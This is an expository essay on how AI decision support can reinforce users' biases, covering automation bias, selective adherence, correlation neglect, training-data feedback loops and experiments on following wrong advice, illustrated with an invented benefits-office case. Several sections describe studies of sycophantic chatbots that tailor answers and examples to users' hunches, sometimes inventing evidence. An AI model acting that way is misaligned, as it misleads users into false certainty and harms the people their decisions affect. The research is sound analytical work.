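# How AI decision support systems can reinforce their users' own biases

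## Decision support and the biases it can bring out

A decision support system is software that gives a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use these systems to read scans, recruiters to sort applications, and judges to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Governments favour this arrangement in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice, where, according to *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), full automation still looks inappropriate or far off. The hope is that the person and the software will compensate for each other's errors, which works only if they make different ones. If they share a bias, or if the person follows only the advice that suits them, the combination can make an existing error harder to correct.

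In an invented example, a benefits officer reviews claims for a childcare allowance. Each claim has a file with income statements, invoices from the childcare provider, and the family's names and address. It also has a fraud score from 0 to 100, which software has computed from past cases. The officer can pay, ask for more documents or open an investigation. In the real Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality as an input.

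### Automation bias, from cockpits to chatbots

Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of one's own checking, even when other information contradicts it. Suppose a claim's score is 85 but every document in the file is in order. An officer shows automation bias by opening an investigation without reading the documents, or by reading them and setting them aside because of the score. Acting on wrong advice like this is a commission error. An omission error, which is easier to overlook, occurs when the score is 10 and the officer pays a claim with forged invoices because the software did not flag it.

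The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. By the 1990s, the industry and its regulators were automating cockpits to reduce human error, and flight computers were taking over route calculation, navigation and fault detection. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, the latter of whom worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that the new aids would also create new kinds of error. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots in cockpits with electronic displays, described the phenomenon as "recently documented". It applied the term to the omission and commission errors that follow when people use automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot making such an error relies on an alarm, or the absence of one, instead of looking at the instruments.

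In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a laboratory task that could produce both omission and commission errors. Students operated a simple flight simulator, knowing that its gauges were always accurate and that its automated monitoring aid was not. In six of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt about something the displays showed, and in six others it gave an instruction that the displays contradicted. Skitka also distinguished two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other information, or they may look at it but give it less weight because it does not come from the automation. Telling people to check the gauges addresses only the failure to look.

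Later work applied the idea of automation bias outside the cockpit. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) connected it to research on complacency, the reduced attention of people who monitor automation while busy with other tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applied both concepts to clinicians, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* applied automation bias to hiring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, extend it to general-purpose AI, including chatbots that help people write. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission and omission errors among therapists who consult AI. Unlike a cockpit alarm, which sounds the same for every user, a language model gives answers that depend on how the user phrases the question.

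The definition of automation bias has also changed slightly. Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc instead tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice against the same contrary evidence. An officer who defers equally to the software and to a senior colleague would show no automation bias on that test, but would still make the errors that come from following the software's bad advice.

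Some users make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a system's advice even though the advice is right or the system is known to be reliable. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention confidence in one's own ability and a belief that the system is inferior as possible reasons. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Trust is a poor proxy for appropriate reliance, since a user can trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

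### When the advice agrees with the user

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies to trust or distrust a machine regardless of what it advises. Confirmation bias depends on the content of the information, because it is the tendency to seek, or give more weight to, information that supports what one already believes. For example, a doctor with a diagnosis in mind dwells on the symptoms that fit it and passes over those that do not.

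Users show selective adherence when they follow a system's advice more often if it matches a stereotype or a prior belief about the case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc derived the idea from research on how officials interpret performance data. They present it as an alternative to automation bias because it predicts that people will defer to the software only some of the time.

False confirmation occurs when a user's judgement is wrong and the advice is wrong in the same way, so the error goes unchallenged. It can happen even when the user isn't selective about which advice to follow. Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes it from two errors that begin with disagreement. In a false conflict error, a clinician abandons a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice. In a true conflict error, a mistaken clinician ignores correct advice.

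Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view the user has expressed. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the values and norms of a given population, or the effort to make them match. A poor match could matter to the benefits officer, because an assistant whose answers reflect one country's norms might treat cash payments to a grandmother as a warning sign when families in another country would think them ordinary.

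### Four routes by which a user's bias can grow

The simplest way software can reinforce bias is that users follow its advice only when it suits what they already believe. Say the officer believes that migrant families cheat more often, and the software's scores flag ten claims from migrant families and ten from other families, all with equally good reason. If the officer investigates nine of the flagged migrant claims and five of the others, the outcome is discriminatory even though the scores were unbiased. This officer would probably have treated the families unequally without any software, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that the score might make things worse. Automation can act as a "moral buffer", meaning that users feel the machine is in charge and so feel less responsible themselves. The officer can also treat a neutral-looking score as permission to act on a prejudice they would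 otherwise have held back. Whether software has these effects more than a human adviser would is an empirical question.

In other cases, the system and its user share the same bias. The system may have been trained on past decisions by people much like the current user. If an office has spent years investigating migrant families on thin grounds, a model trained on its files can reproduce that pattern. An officer who already suspects a family then treats a high score as independent evidence, although the suspicion and the score have the same origin. This can happen even to an officer who weighs every score with the same care.

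A system that adapts to its user can start agreeing with them immediately. Suppose the officer tells a chat assistant that a claim looks suspicious and asks for an assessment. A sycophantic model will lean towards suspicion and return the officer's own opinion, better written and with supporting reasons. A colleague who typed the opposite hunch about the same file might get the opposite answer. This can happen without any fixed prejudice in the training data, and it can reinforce different errors in different users.

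The slowest way for a system to reinforce its users' biases is through its later training data. High scores lead to investigations, investigations produce records of fraud, and developers use the records to train the next version. If officers check 200 claims from one district and 40 from another, and 5 per cent of the checked claims in each are fraudulent, they will record ten frauds in the first district and two in the second. A model that treats every unchecked claim as honest will learn that fraud is more common in the first district. Developers could avoid that particular mistake by counting frauds per check, but only if officers had chosen the claims more or less at random within each district, and in practice officers choose them using the earlier scores.

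All four routes start from a bias that the user already has. A user can also pick up a bias from the system, as when an officer with no view about migrant families comes to suspect them after months of skewed scores. The harm to claimants may look the same in both cases, but to show that a system reinforced a bias, a researcher has to know what the user thought before receiving the advice.

### Two ways to measure reliance

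Most experiments on reliance use some version of a two-by-two table, which sorts decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the user followed it.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table records outcomes, not the reasoning behind them. The over-reliance cell includes both officers who check the whole file carefully and still accept a wrong score and officers who never open the file. It also combines officers who abandoned a correct judgement because of the score with officers who had already reached the same wrong judgement before they saw it.

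To separate those officers, a study has to ask for a judgement before showing the advice. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible cases. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their *Reply to* Rosenbacke and two co-authors, argue that researchers should count all eight, including the successes. Many recent studies use a narrower pair of measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Max Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the right answer when their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer when their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. These are good measures of how people handle disagreement, but they can't be used to detect false confirmation because they leave out every case in which user and system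 agreed from the start.

For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* sets out in this form:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer first puts the chance of fraud at 40 per cent, the software puts it at 60, and the officer settles on 55. The officer has moved 15 points out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, 0.5 that the user met it halfway, and 1 that the user adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in an appendix, which would turn 0.75 into 1.33.)

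Small choices in the calculation affect what it can measure. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute differences and caps the weight at 1 when the user overshoots the advice. With absolute differences, an officer who reacts against the software and drops from 40 to 35 gets a weight of 0.25, the same as one who moves up to 45. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 may describe a group in which everyone compromises or one in which half the members ignore the advice and half adopt it outright.

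The weight of advice also does not measure accuracy. A weight of 0.75 is good if the true value is near 60 and bad if it is near 40. When the advice equals the user's first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. Researchers who want to study agreement therefore need another measure, such as the user's confidence before and after the advice or their willingness to look at further evidence. Selective adherence is easier to detect with the standard tools, because it appears as a gap when researchers calculate reliance separately for advice that fits the user's beliefs and advice that does not.

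### Why the routes call for different remedies

Making a system more accurate can reduce wrong advice, but it does little about an officer who overrides half the scores for one group and hardly any for the other. A remedy for that bias has to address the officer's decisions, for instance by comparing override rates across groups or requiring officers to explain their overrides. A general warning to distrust the software could even backfire, because officers could use it to justify rejecting scores they don't like.

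Cognitive forcing, a popular protection against automation bias, is an interface step that makes users think before accepting advice, often by deciding first. This helps an officer whose own judgement is sound, but one who shares a prejudice reflected in the training data will write down the wrong answer, see the software give the same answer, and perhaps feel surer than before. For such shared errors, it helps to have information from a different source, such as a corrected model or a reviewer who does not share the office's assumptions.

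If a model adapts to its user, the officer can form a view first, as long as the model does not receive it. Developers can also train models to keep their answers steady when users push back. Cultural prompting, a method of cultural alignment, means telling a model which culture to answer for. It may stop the model from misreading a family's ordinary arrangements, but if the prompt also brings in that culture's common prejudices, an officer who holds them will meet less resistance from the model.

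Reviewing a single file, however carefully, will not reveal a feedback loop in the training data, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. To detect one, the office would need to investigate some claims at random, whatever their score, and keep those results separate from the results of investigations that the scores prompted.

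## How agreement from a machine can strengthen an error

The more likely an adviser is to agree with a mistake, the less the adviser's agreement should raise someone's confidence. If the adviser would have agreed either way, the agreement is no evidence that the person is right. A few simple models, with invented numbers, show how users can misjudge this and how an error can grow as a result.

### Advice that repeats what the user already knows

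Suppose the benefits officer is 70 per cent sure that a claim is fraudulent, and that officers who feel this sure are right 70 per cent of the time. The software labels each claim fraudulent or honest, and it is right for 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 80 per cent of honest ones. It labels this claim fraudulent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The officer starts at odds of 70 to 30, or 7/3. A verdict of fraud is four times as likely for a fraudulent claim (80 per cent) as for an honest one (20 per cent), so the officer multiplies the odds by four and gets 28/3, which is a probability of 28/31, or about 90 per cent.

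Now suppose the software copies the officer's opinion on a random half of claims, perhaps because the officer's notes are among its inputs, and assesses the other half independently. When the officer is right, the software agrees 90 per cent of the time (all of the copied half, plus 80 per cent of the other half). When the officer is wrong, the software agrees 60 per cent of the time. Agreement is only 1.5 times as likely when the officer is right, so it raises the odds that the officer is right from 7/3 to 3.5, a probability of 78 per cent. If the software always copies, agreement is equally likely either way, and the officer's confidence should stay at 70 per cent.

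| How the software reaches its verdict | Agrees when the officer is right | Agrees when the officer is wrong | Confidence that agreement justifies | Shared errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 20% | 90% | 60 |
| Copies half the time | 90% | 60% | 78% | 180 |
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 70% | 300 |

An officer who assumes the software is independent multiplies the odds of fraud by four in every row and ends at 90 per cent. The officer already leaned towards fraud, so the verdict doesn't change, but the extra confidence can change what the office does. If it stops payments at 85 per cent certainty, this officer will stop payment in all three situations, although that is justified only when the software is independent.

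The copying is hard to detect from the software's track record. On claims like these, the half-copying version is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the independent version. Its disagreement is equally informative, because it can disagree only on claims it has judged independently. With either version, a contrary verdict should lower the officer's confidence to 37 per cent, but the half-copying version disagrees on 190 claims in 1,000 instead of 380.

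Copying here stands for anything that makes the user and the AI err together, such as training data from like-minded colleagues. Economists call it "correlation neglect" when people fail to allow for such shared evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this neglect for numerical estimates. The user and the AI draw cues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the user already has. If the overlap is below half, even a weak AI improves the estimates of a user who neglects the correlation. Above half, a weak AI makes them worse, because double-counting the shared cues does more harm than the new cues do good. With an overlap of 0.6, and a user whose own cues carry as much information as their prior knowledge, the AI must be at least 40 per cent as informative as the user to help. A user who allowed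 correctly for the overlap would never do worse by seeing the advice.

In the model, better AI eventually helps, but it need not reduce the overlap. An AI that collects more cues at random from the same pool picks up familiar and new ones in the same proportions as before.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, propose a way to test whether users neglect overlap. They pair the same people with two AI systems that overlap with them to different degrees. People who understand the overlap will give less weight to the more redundant system, and people who neglect it won't adjust. If users did adjust fully, the jump to 90 per cent would not describe them. Kong and colleagues applied the method to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, but the overlap was too small for them to measure users' awareness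 of it well.

In their data, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. The simple model leaves out this underweighting. An officer who discounted the software that heavily would multiply the odds by about 1.5 instead of four, and end at 78 per cent. That happens to be the right answer for software that copies half the time, but it is too low for independent software and too high for software that only copies. Distrust can therefore partly cancel double-counting, and a campaign to make users trust the system more could remove that protection.

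Experts seem to treat AI advice as independent of their own judgement even when both rest on the same evidence, and also to give it too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions made from the same images. The predictions were more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve diagnosis on average. They helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Of the models of belief that Agarwal and colleagues compared, the best fit was one in which radiologists make both mistakes. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, also moved towards the advice but not far enough. I would therefore take the independence assumption seriously and treat the full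 jump to 90 per cent as an upper limit.

Asking several systems doesn't necessarily help. Three independent advisers, each right 80 per cent of the time, are all wrong on 0.8 per cent of questions, and when they all agree, their answer is right 98 per cent of the time. If all three instead share one adviser's answer on half of the questions, they are all wrong on 10.4 per cent, and their agreed answer is right only 86 per cent of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that users who see only the verdicts can't distinguish these situations, because a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one.

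### Examples that come from the user's own hypothesis

Besides agreeing, a chat assistant can supply cases, arguments and facts that feel like fresh evidence even when the user's own question determined which ones appeared. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out what happens to a perfectly rational user who doesn't know that their question influenced the selection.

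Suppose 1,000 officers are each 70 per cent sure that invoices from grandparents usually indicate fraud. If they are right, 80 per cent of past cases with such invoices were fraudulent, and if they are wrong, 20 per cent were. Each officer tells the assistant a hunch and asks for an example. Batista and Griffiths assume that a person's chance of voicing a hypothesis equals their confidence in it, so 700 officers suggest fraud and 300 suggest innocence.

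A sycophantic assistant picks its example as if the officer's hunch were true. Of the 700 officers who suggested fraud, 560 see a fraudulent case and 140 an honest one. Of the 300 who suggested innocence, 60 see a fraudulent case and 240 an honest one. The 620 officers who see fraud move to 90 per cent, by the same arithmetic as before, and the 380 who see an honest claim drop to 37 per cent. The average is still exactly 70 per cent.

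An impartial assistant would have drawn its examples from the real files. If the suspicion were false, only 200 officers would have seen a fraudulent case, and the average belief in fraud would have fallen to 48 per cent. If it were true, the average would have risen to 80 per cent. With the sycophantic assistant, the average stays at 70 per cent whether or not the suspicion is true, so the group has learned nothing from the examples.

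The general proof follows the same steps. Write p(h) for the user's current belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d | h) for the probability of seeing example d if h is true. After seeing d, a rational user's belief in h becomes

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ the user considers. To find the average new belief, multiply this by the probability that the assistant shows d, and add up over all possible examples. The assistant draws d from the hypothesis that the user voiced, and the user voices each one with probability p(h′), so the probability of showing d is Σ p(d | h′) p(h′). That is the denominator of the fraction above. The two cancel and leave p(d | h) p(h), which adds up to p(h) over all the examples, because the probabilities of all possible examples under h sum to one. The average belief after the exchange equals the average before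 it, and the same holds for every later exchange.

Individual officers' beliefs do change. After one example, their average confidence in whichever answer they now favour rises from 70 to 80 per cent. Some become less sure, because an example based on a hunch can still count against it. But over many exchanges, almost everyone approaches certainty. Regardless of the facts, about 700 of the 1,000 end up convinced that the invoices indicate fraud, and about 300 that they don't.

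None of these officers has confirmation bias. They don't look for evidence that supports their hunch, and they give full weight to examples that contradict it. Their only mistake is about where the examples come from. If they knew that the assistant had chosen a case to fit their hunch, they would treat it like the verdict of software that always copies them, and stay at 70 per cent. Advice to keep an open mind would therefore not help them. Real users may also have confirmation bias, which would add to the effect.

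The average stays exactly the same because people voice their hypotheses in proportion to belief. If all 1,000 officers instead voiced the likelier one, 800 would see a fraudulent case and the average would rise to 80 per cent, again whether or not the suspicion was true. The group would become surer of its starting opinion, which is worse than no change if that opinion is wrong.

A researcher can test whether a particular assistant chooses examples to fit the user's hunch by giving it opposite hunches about the same files. If it returns the same examples both times, it doesn't work this way. The explanation would also fail if confirming examples didn't make users more confident, but in Batista and Griffiths's own rule-guessing experiment, an ordinary chatbot did raise participants' confidence.

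In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a rational user, who started undecided, and a chatbot that was sycophantic in some share of its replies. They counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that was sycophantic in every reply and could invent evidence. Even sycophancy in 10 per cent of replies raised the rate measurably.

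Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but did not end it, since a selection of true facts can mislead. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped much more. These users soon recognised constant flattery and stopped learning from the chatbot, but moderate flattery could still mislead them. When the simulation combined the two remedies, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the chatbot that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective facts are harder to detect than inventions. The simulated users were ideal reasoners, so we can't infer from these results how often real people become falsely certain.

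### Even-handed advice that users follow unevenly

The models so far concern how users weigh advice. Selective adherence calls for a count of how often they act on it.

Suppose the software flags 300 of 1,000 claims from migrant families and 300 of 1,000 from other families, and the flags are equally justified in both groups. Officers investigate 80 per cent of the flagged claims from migrant families and 60 per cent of those from other families, which makes 240 investigations against 180. The officers' choices account for the whole gap of 60, since there would have been 210 investigations in each group if they had followed up 70 per cent of the flags in both.

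Changing the software's threshold won't close the gap in investigations. If the software raised half as many flags, officers would open 120 investigations of migrant families and 90 of other families, so a migrant family would still be a third more likely to face one. If the software also flags migrant families more often, the two biases multiply. With 360 flags for migrant families and 300 for other families, the same officers would open 288 and 180 investigations, a ratio of 1.6.

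This calculation shows where the gap arises, but to tell whether the software widened it, we need to know how many investigations officers opened before they had the software. If they used to open 200 investigations of one group and 150 of the other, the ratio was already four to three, and the flags have only increased the total. If they used to open 200 and 190, the flags have increased the effect of an existing prejudice.

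The model also assumes that the flags are equally reliable for both groups and that officers investigate nothing else. If flags on other families were more often wrong, overriding more of them could be good judgement. Researchers could test for prejudice by giving officers identical files and flags and changing only the family's apparent background. If officers followed the flags equally often for both groups, that would be evidence against prejudice as the explanation.

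Software can also leave a prejudice unchanged if its predictions ignore the groups concerned. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a user who overestimates the difference between two groups and then sees a prediction that ignores group membership. Suppose an officer believes that 10 per cent of migrant families and 4 per cent of others cheat, when the true figure is 5 per cent for both. The software reports an overall rate of 5 per cent. The officer had expected 7, so sensibly lowers both estimates by two points, to 8 and 2, which leaves the imagined gap at six points. Separate figures for each group would have removed it.

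Gillis and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where people estimated test-takers' mathematics scores. When participants saw average scores that combined men and women, they rated women lower overall, although women had done better. The difference disappeared when they saw separate averages for men and women. Much of it seems to have come from misunderstanding how education related to scores among women and men, rather than from rating women lower than men with the same profile. The result suggests that keeping group membership out of a prediction may not prevent bias, but it isn't a general case against doing so, since there may also be legal reasons to leave it out.

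### Outputs that return as training data

Officers' decisions can skew the data that a later version of the system learns from, as in the earlier example of unequal checking. The system's own answers can also skew that data if they are used as labels.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier trained to maximise accuracy will label every one a nurse. If users post as many pictures with the classifier's labels as the dataset originally contained, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Another batch of the same size raises it to 89 per cent.

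One way to slow this down is to keep adding labels from people. If people label half of each new batch correctly, the share of pictures labelled as nurses rises slowly but never passes 83 per cent. The other way is for the classifier to reproduce the proportions in its data by labelling a random two thirds of the pictures as nurses, which keeps the share at 67 per cent. But these random labels are correct only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for labelling everyone a nurse.

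Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a limit on how far the bias can drift from the original human labels, however many times developers retrain:

greatest drift = (m + k) / m × δ

Here m is the number of new examples people label in each round, k is the number the model labels, and δ is the largest gap the training method leaves between the bias of a model's outputs and the bias of its training data. If δ is one percentage point and the model supplies 80 per cent of the new labels, the drift can't exceed five points. If the model supplies half, the limit is two points. The result holds only if δ doesn't grow with the dataset and the people's labels keep coming from the same distribution.

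Their experiments, on systems that are now old and small, produced both outcomes. An image classifier was trained on data in which half the pictures showed dogs. When the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, the share of dogs among its predictions rose by only 0.8 points. A system that described activities in photographs did much worse. For activities in which women made up 70 per cent of the people in the data, the first model already predicted women about 90 per cent of the time, and this rose to 97 per cent after 16 rounds. For activities with a male majority, predictions shifted towards men. In one test of text generation, where the model always searched for the most probable wording, repetition grew beyond the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had expected that such a method might not meet their conditions.

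For decision support, the formula's weak point is m, which covers only labels from people the model has not influenced. That excludes officers who record their decisions after seeing the score. *Beyond Isolation* (Von Felten, 2025) cites experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which biased AI made users' own judgements more biased. In an office where everyone sees the scores first, m may be close to zero, and the formula then sets no useful limit. Sending a random fifth of claims to officers without scores would restore a useful limit and also provide a test. If successive versions of the software stay equally close to those officers' decisions, the loop isn't amplifying anything.

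Users and a model can also increase each other's confidence without any labels. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people who each gather their own evidence and also consult one model, which learns from all of them. Each person treats the model as an independent source, so when it repeats their own opinion, they count that as outside support. Whether this feedback leads the group to a false belief depends on the number of users multiplied by the weight the model gives each user and the weight each user gives the model. With 100 users and weights of 0.1 both ways, the product is one. In simulations with a product of 0.9, the group's beliefs approached the truth. With a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value with growing confidence in every run.

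Chatbots have far more than a hundred users, but the weights probably shrink as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in real conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts, although in other cases variety increased over time. A fall in variety is only indirect evidence, since people can also converge on a true belief.

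## Experiments on following wrong advice

The models so far assume that users move some way towards a system's advice. To test this when the advice is wrong, researchers set people a task, give them some bad advice and count how often they follow it. Most of these experiments show users adopting the system's errors rather than having their own biases reinforced, but the results also show how much a human check protects against a biased system.

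Skitka's flight simulator worked this way. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) cites a 1998 study in which Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones, which suggests that experience is no sure protection. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and two colleagues found that clinicians gave up a right judgement for wrong advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that wrong advice made a wrong clinical decision 26 per cent more likely, which would raise an error rate of 20 per cent to about 25 per cent.

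Those reviews mostly covered conventional software. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from the following decade, with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations could make a system more acceptable to users but often did not make decisions more accurate. Very technical or very simple explanations could even reinforce misplaced trust. Getting users to check the output looked more promising. The 35 studies are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and left out conference papers, where much of the research on human-computer interaction appears.

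Percentages in this field depend heavily on what the researchers divide by. Suppose the benefits officer judges 100 claims before seeing the software's verdicts, and the software is wrong about 20 of them. The officer starts with the right answer on 15 of those 20 and abandons it on six after seeing the verdicts. Researchers variously report such a result as a share of all claims (6 per cent), of the claims with wrong advice (30 per cent), or of the claims on which the software could have misled the officer (40 per cent).

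### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest of these experiments has a military setting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

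Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

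Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes switches after both right and wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how often people followed wrong advice. It also includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, which should have been about half of them because the advice was right half the time. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, they must have switched in nearly half of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them.

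Participants had good reason to defer to a trained adviser, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but nothing in its description suggested that. Participants who did well in practice deferred less. Those with a perfect score switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

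Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated how often people at each level would switch their answers after AI advice. The rate was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

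Since the measure covers both right and wrong advice, the fall at the top could reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. Another result supports better judgement as the explanation. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of advice-led switches that corrected an error rather than created one rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

Participants switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more readily than the human. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted statistically for differences between the nine countries but did not compare the countries' rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether people in some countries defer more than people in others.

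### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army. It compares the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Its analysis of wrong advice uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the answer themselves.

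| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after any advice, from a human or AI | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians on either measure. Kahn and colleagues call the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures the rates of automation bias, but the number of rounds they report suggests that they divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The estimates of 18.2 and 8.3 per cent are closer to what most readers would take the term to mean. (The paper also gives overall switching rates of 11.6 and 6.5 per cent, about half of those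 in the table, without explaining the difference.)

Even the higher estimates probably understate how easily wrong advice could make participants abandon a right answer, since those who started with the wrong answer could not switch to it. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice, civilians gave up about 35 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and cadets about 11 per cent.

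Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They report this "algorithm aversion" in about 45 per cent of all rounds in each group. But only about half of the rounds had right advice, so this would mean that participants rejected nearly all of it. The figure almost certainly includes many rounds in which the participant had the right answer from the start and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence of aversion to the algorithm.

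Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better partly because of their education and their training with AI, although they say they can't prove it. The cadets were clearly better at the task to begin with, and people who can identify a plane need advice less. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may have accounted for only part of the difference in skill.

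The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed enough to matter, yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI index to greater exposure since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the statistical model did not adjust for country. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course, earned a small amount of course credit, and may have taken the task more seriously than members of a survey panel.

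Across both groups, the index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI training in particular protects people from doing so. If West Point does protect cadets, it may be through something the index doesn't measure, such as general practice in making decisions, or through the kind of student it admits. An experiment that trained a random half of the cadets before the test could settle whether the training helps.

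The cadets responded more sensibly than the civilians to what they were told about the adviser. On the paper's lower measure of switching, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. The quality of the advice was the same under both descriptions in this experiment, but outside a laboratory a well-tested system would usually give better advice.

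### Checking values that software has filled in

Office software often fills in an answer for a person to approve. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers, who had prepared the figures themselves, made the first three either all right or all wrong to test the effect of first impressions. They scored the workers on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

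The workers caught some kinds of error more often than others. They corrected 82 per cent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but they caught only 31 per cent of errors when they had to apply the task's rules about which emissions count.

The missed errors cannot all be attributed to automation bias, because nobody did the task without the suggestions, and some workers might have misapplied the same rules on their own. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising that required specialised knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21 per cent of workers judged it correctly. The rest rejected good advice, which suggests that they were more confused by the subject than deferential to the AI.

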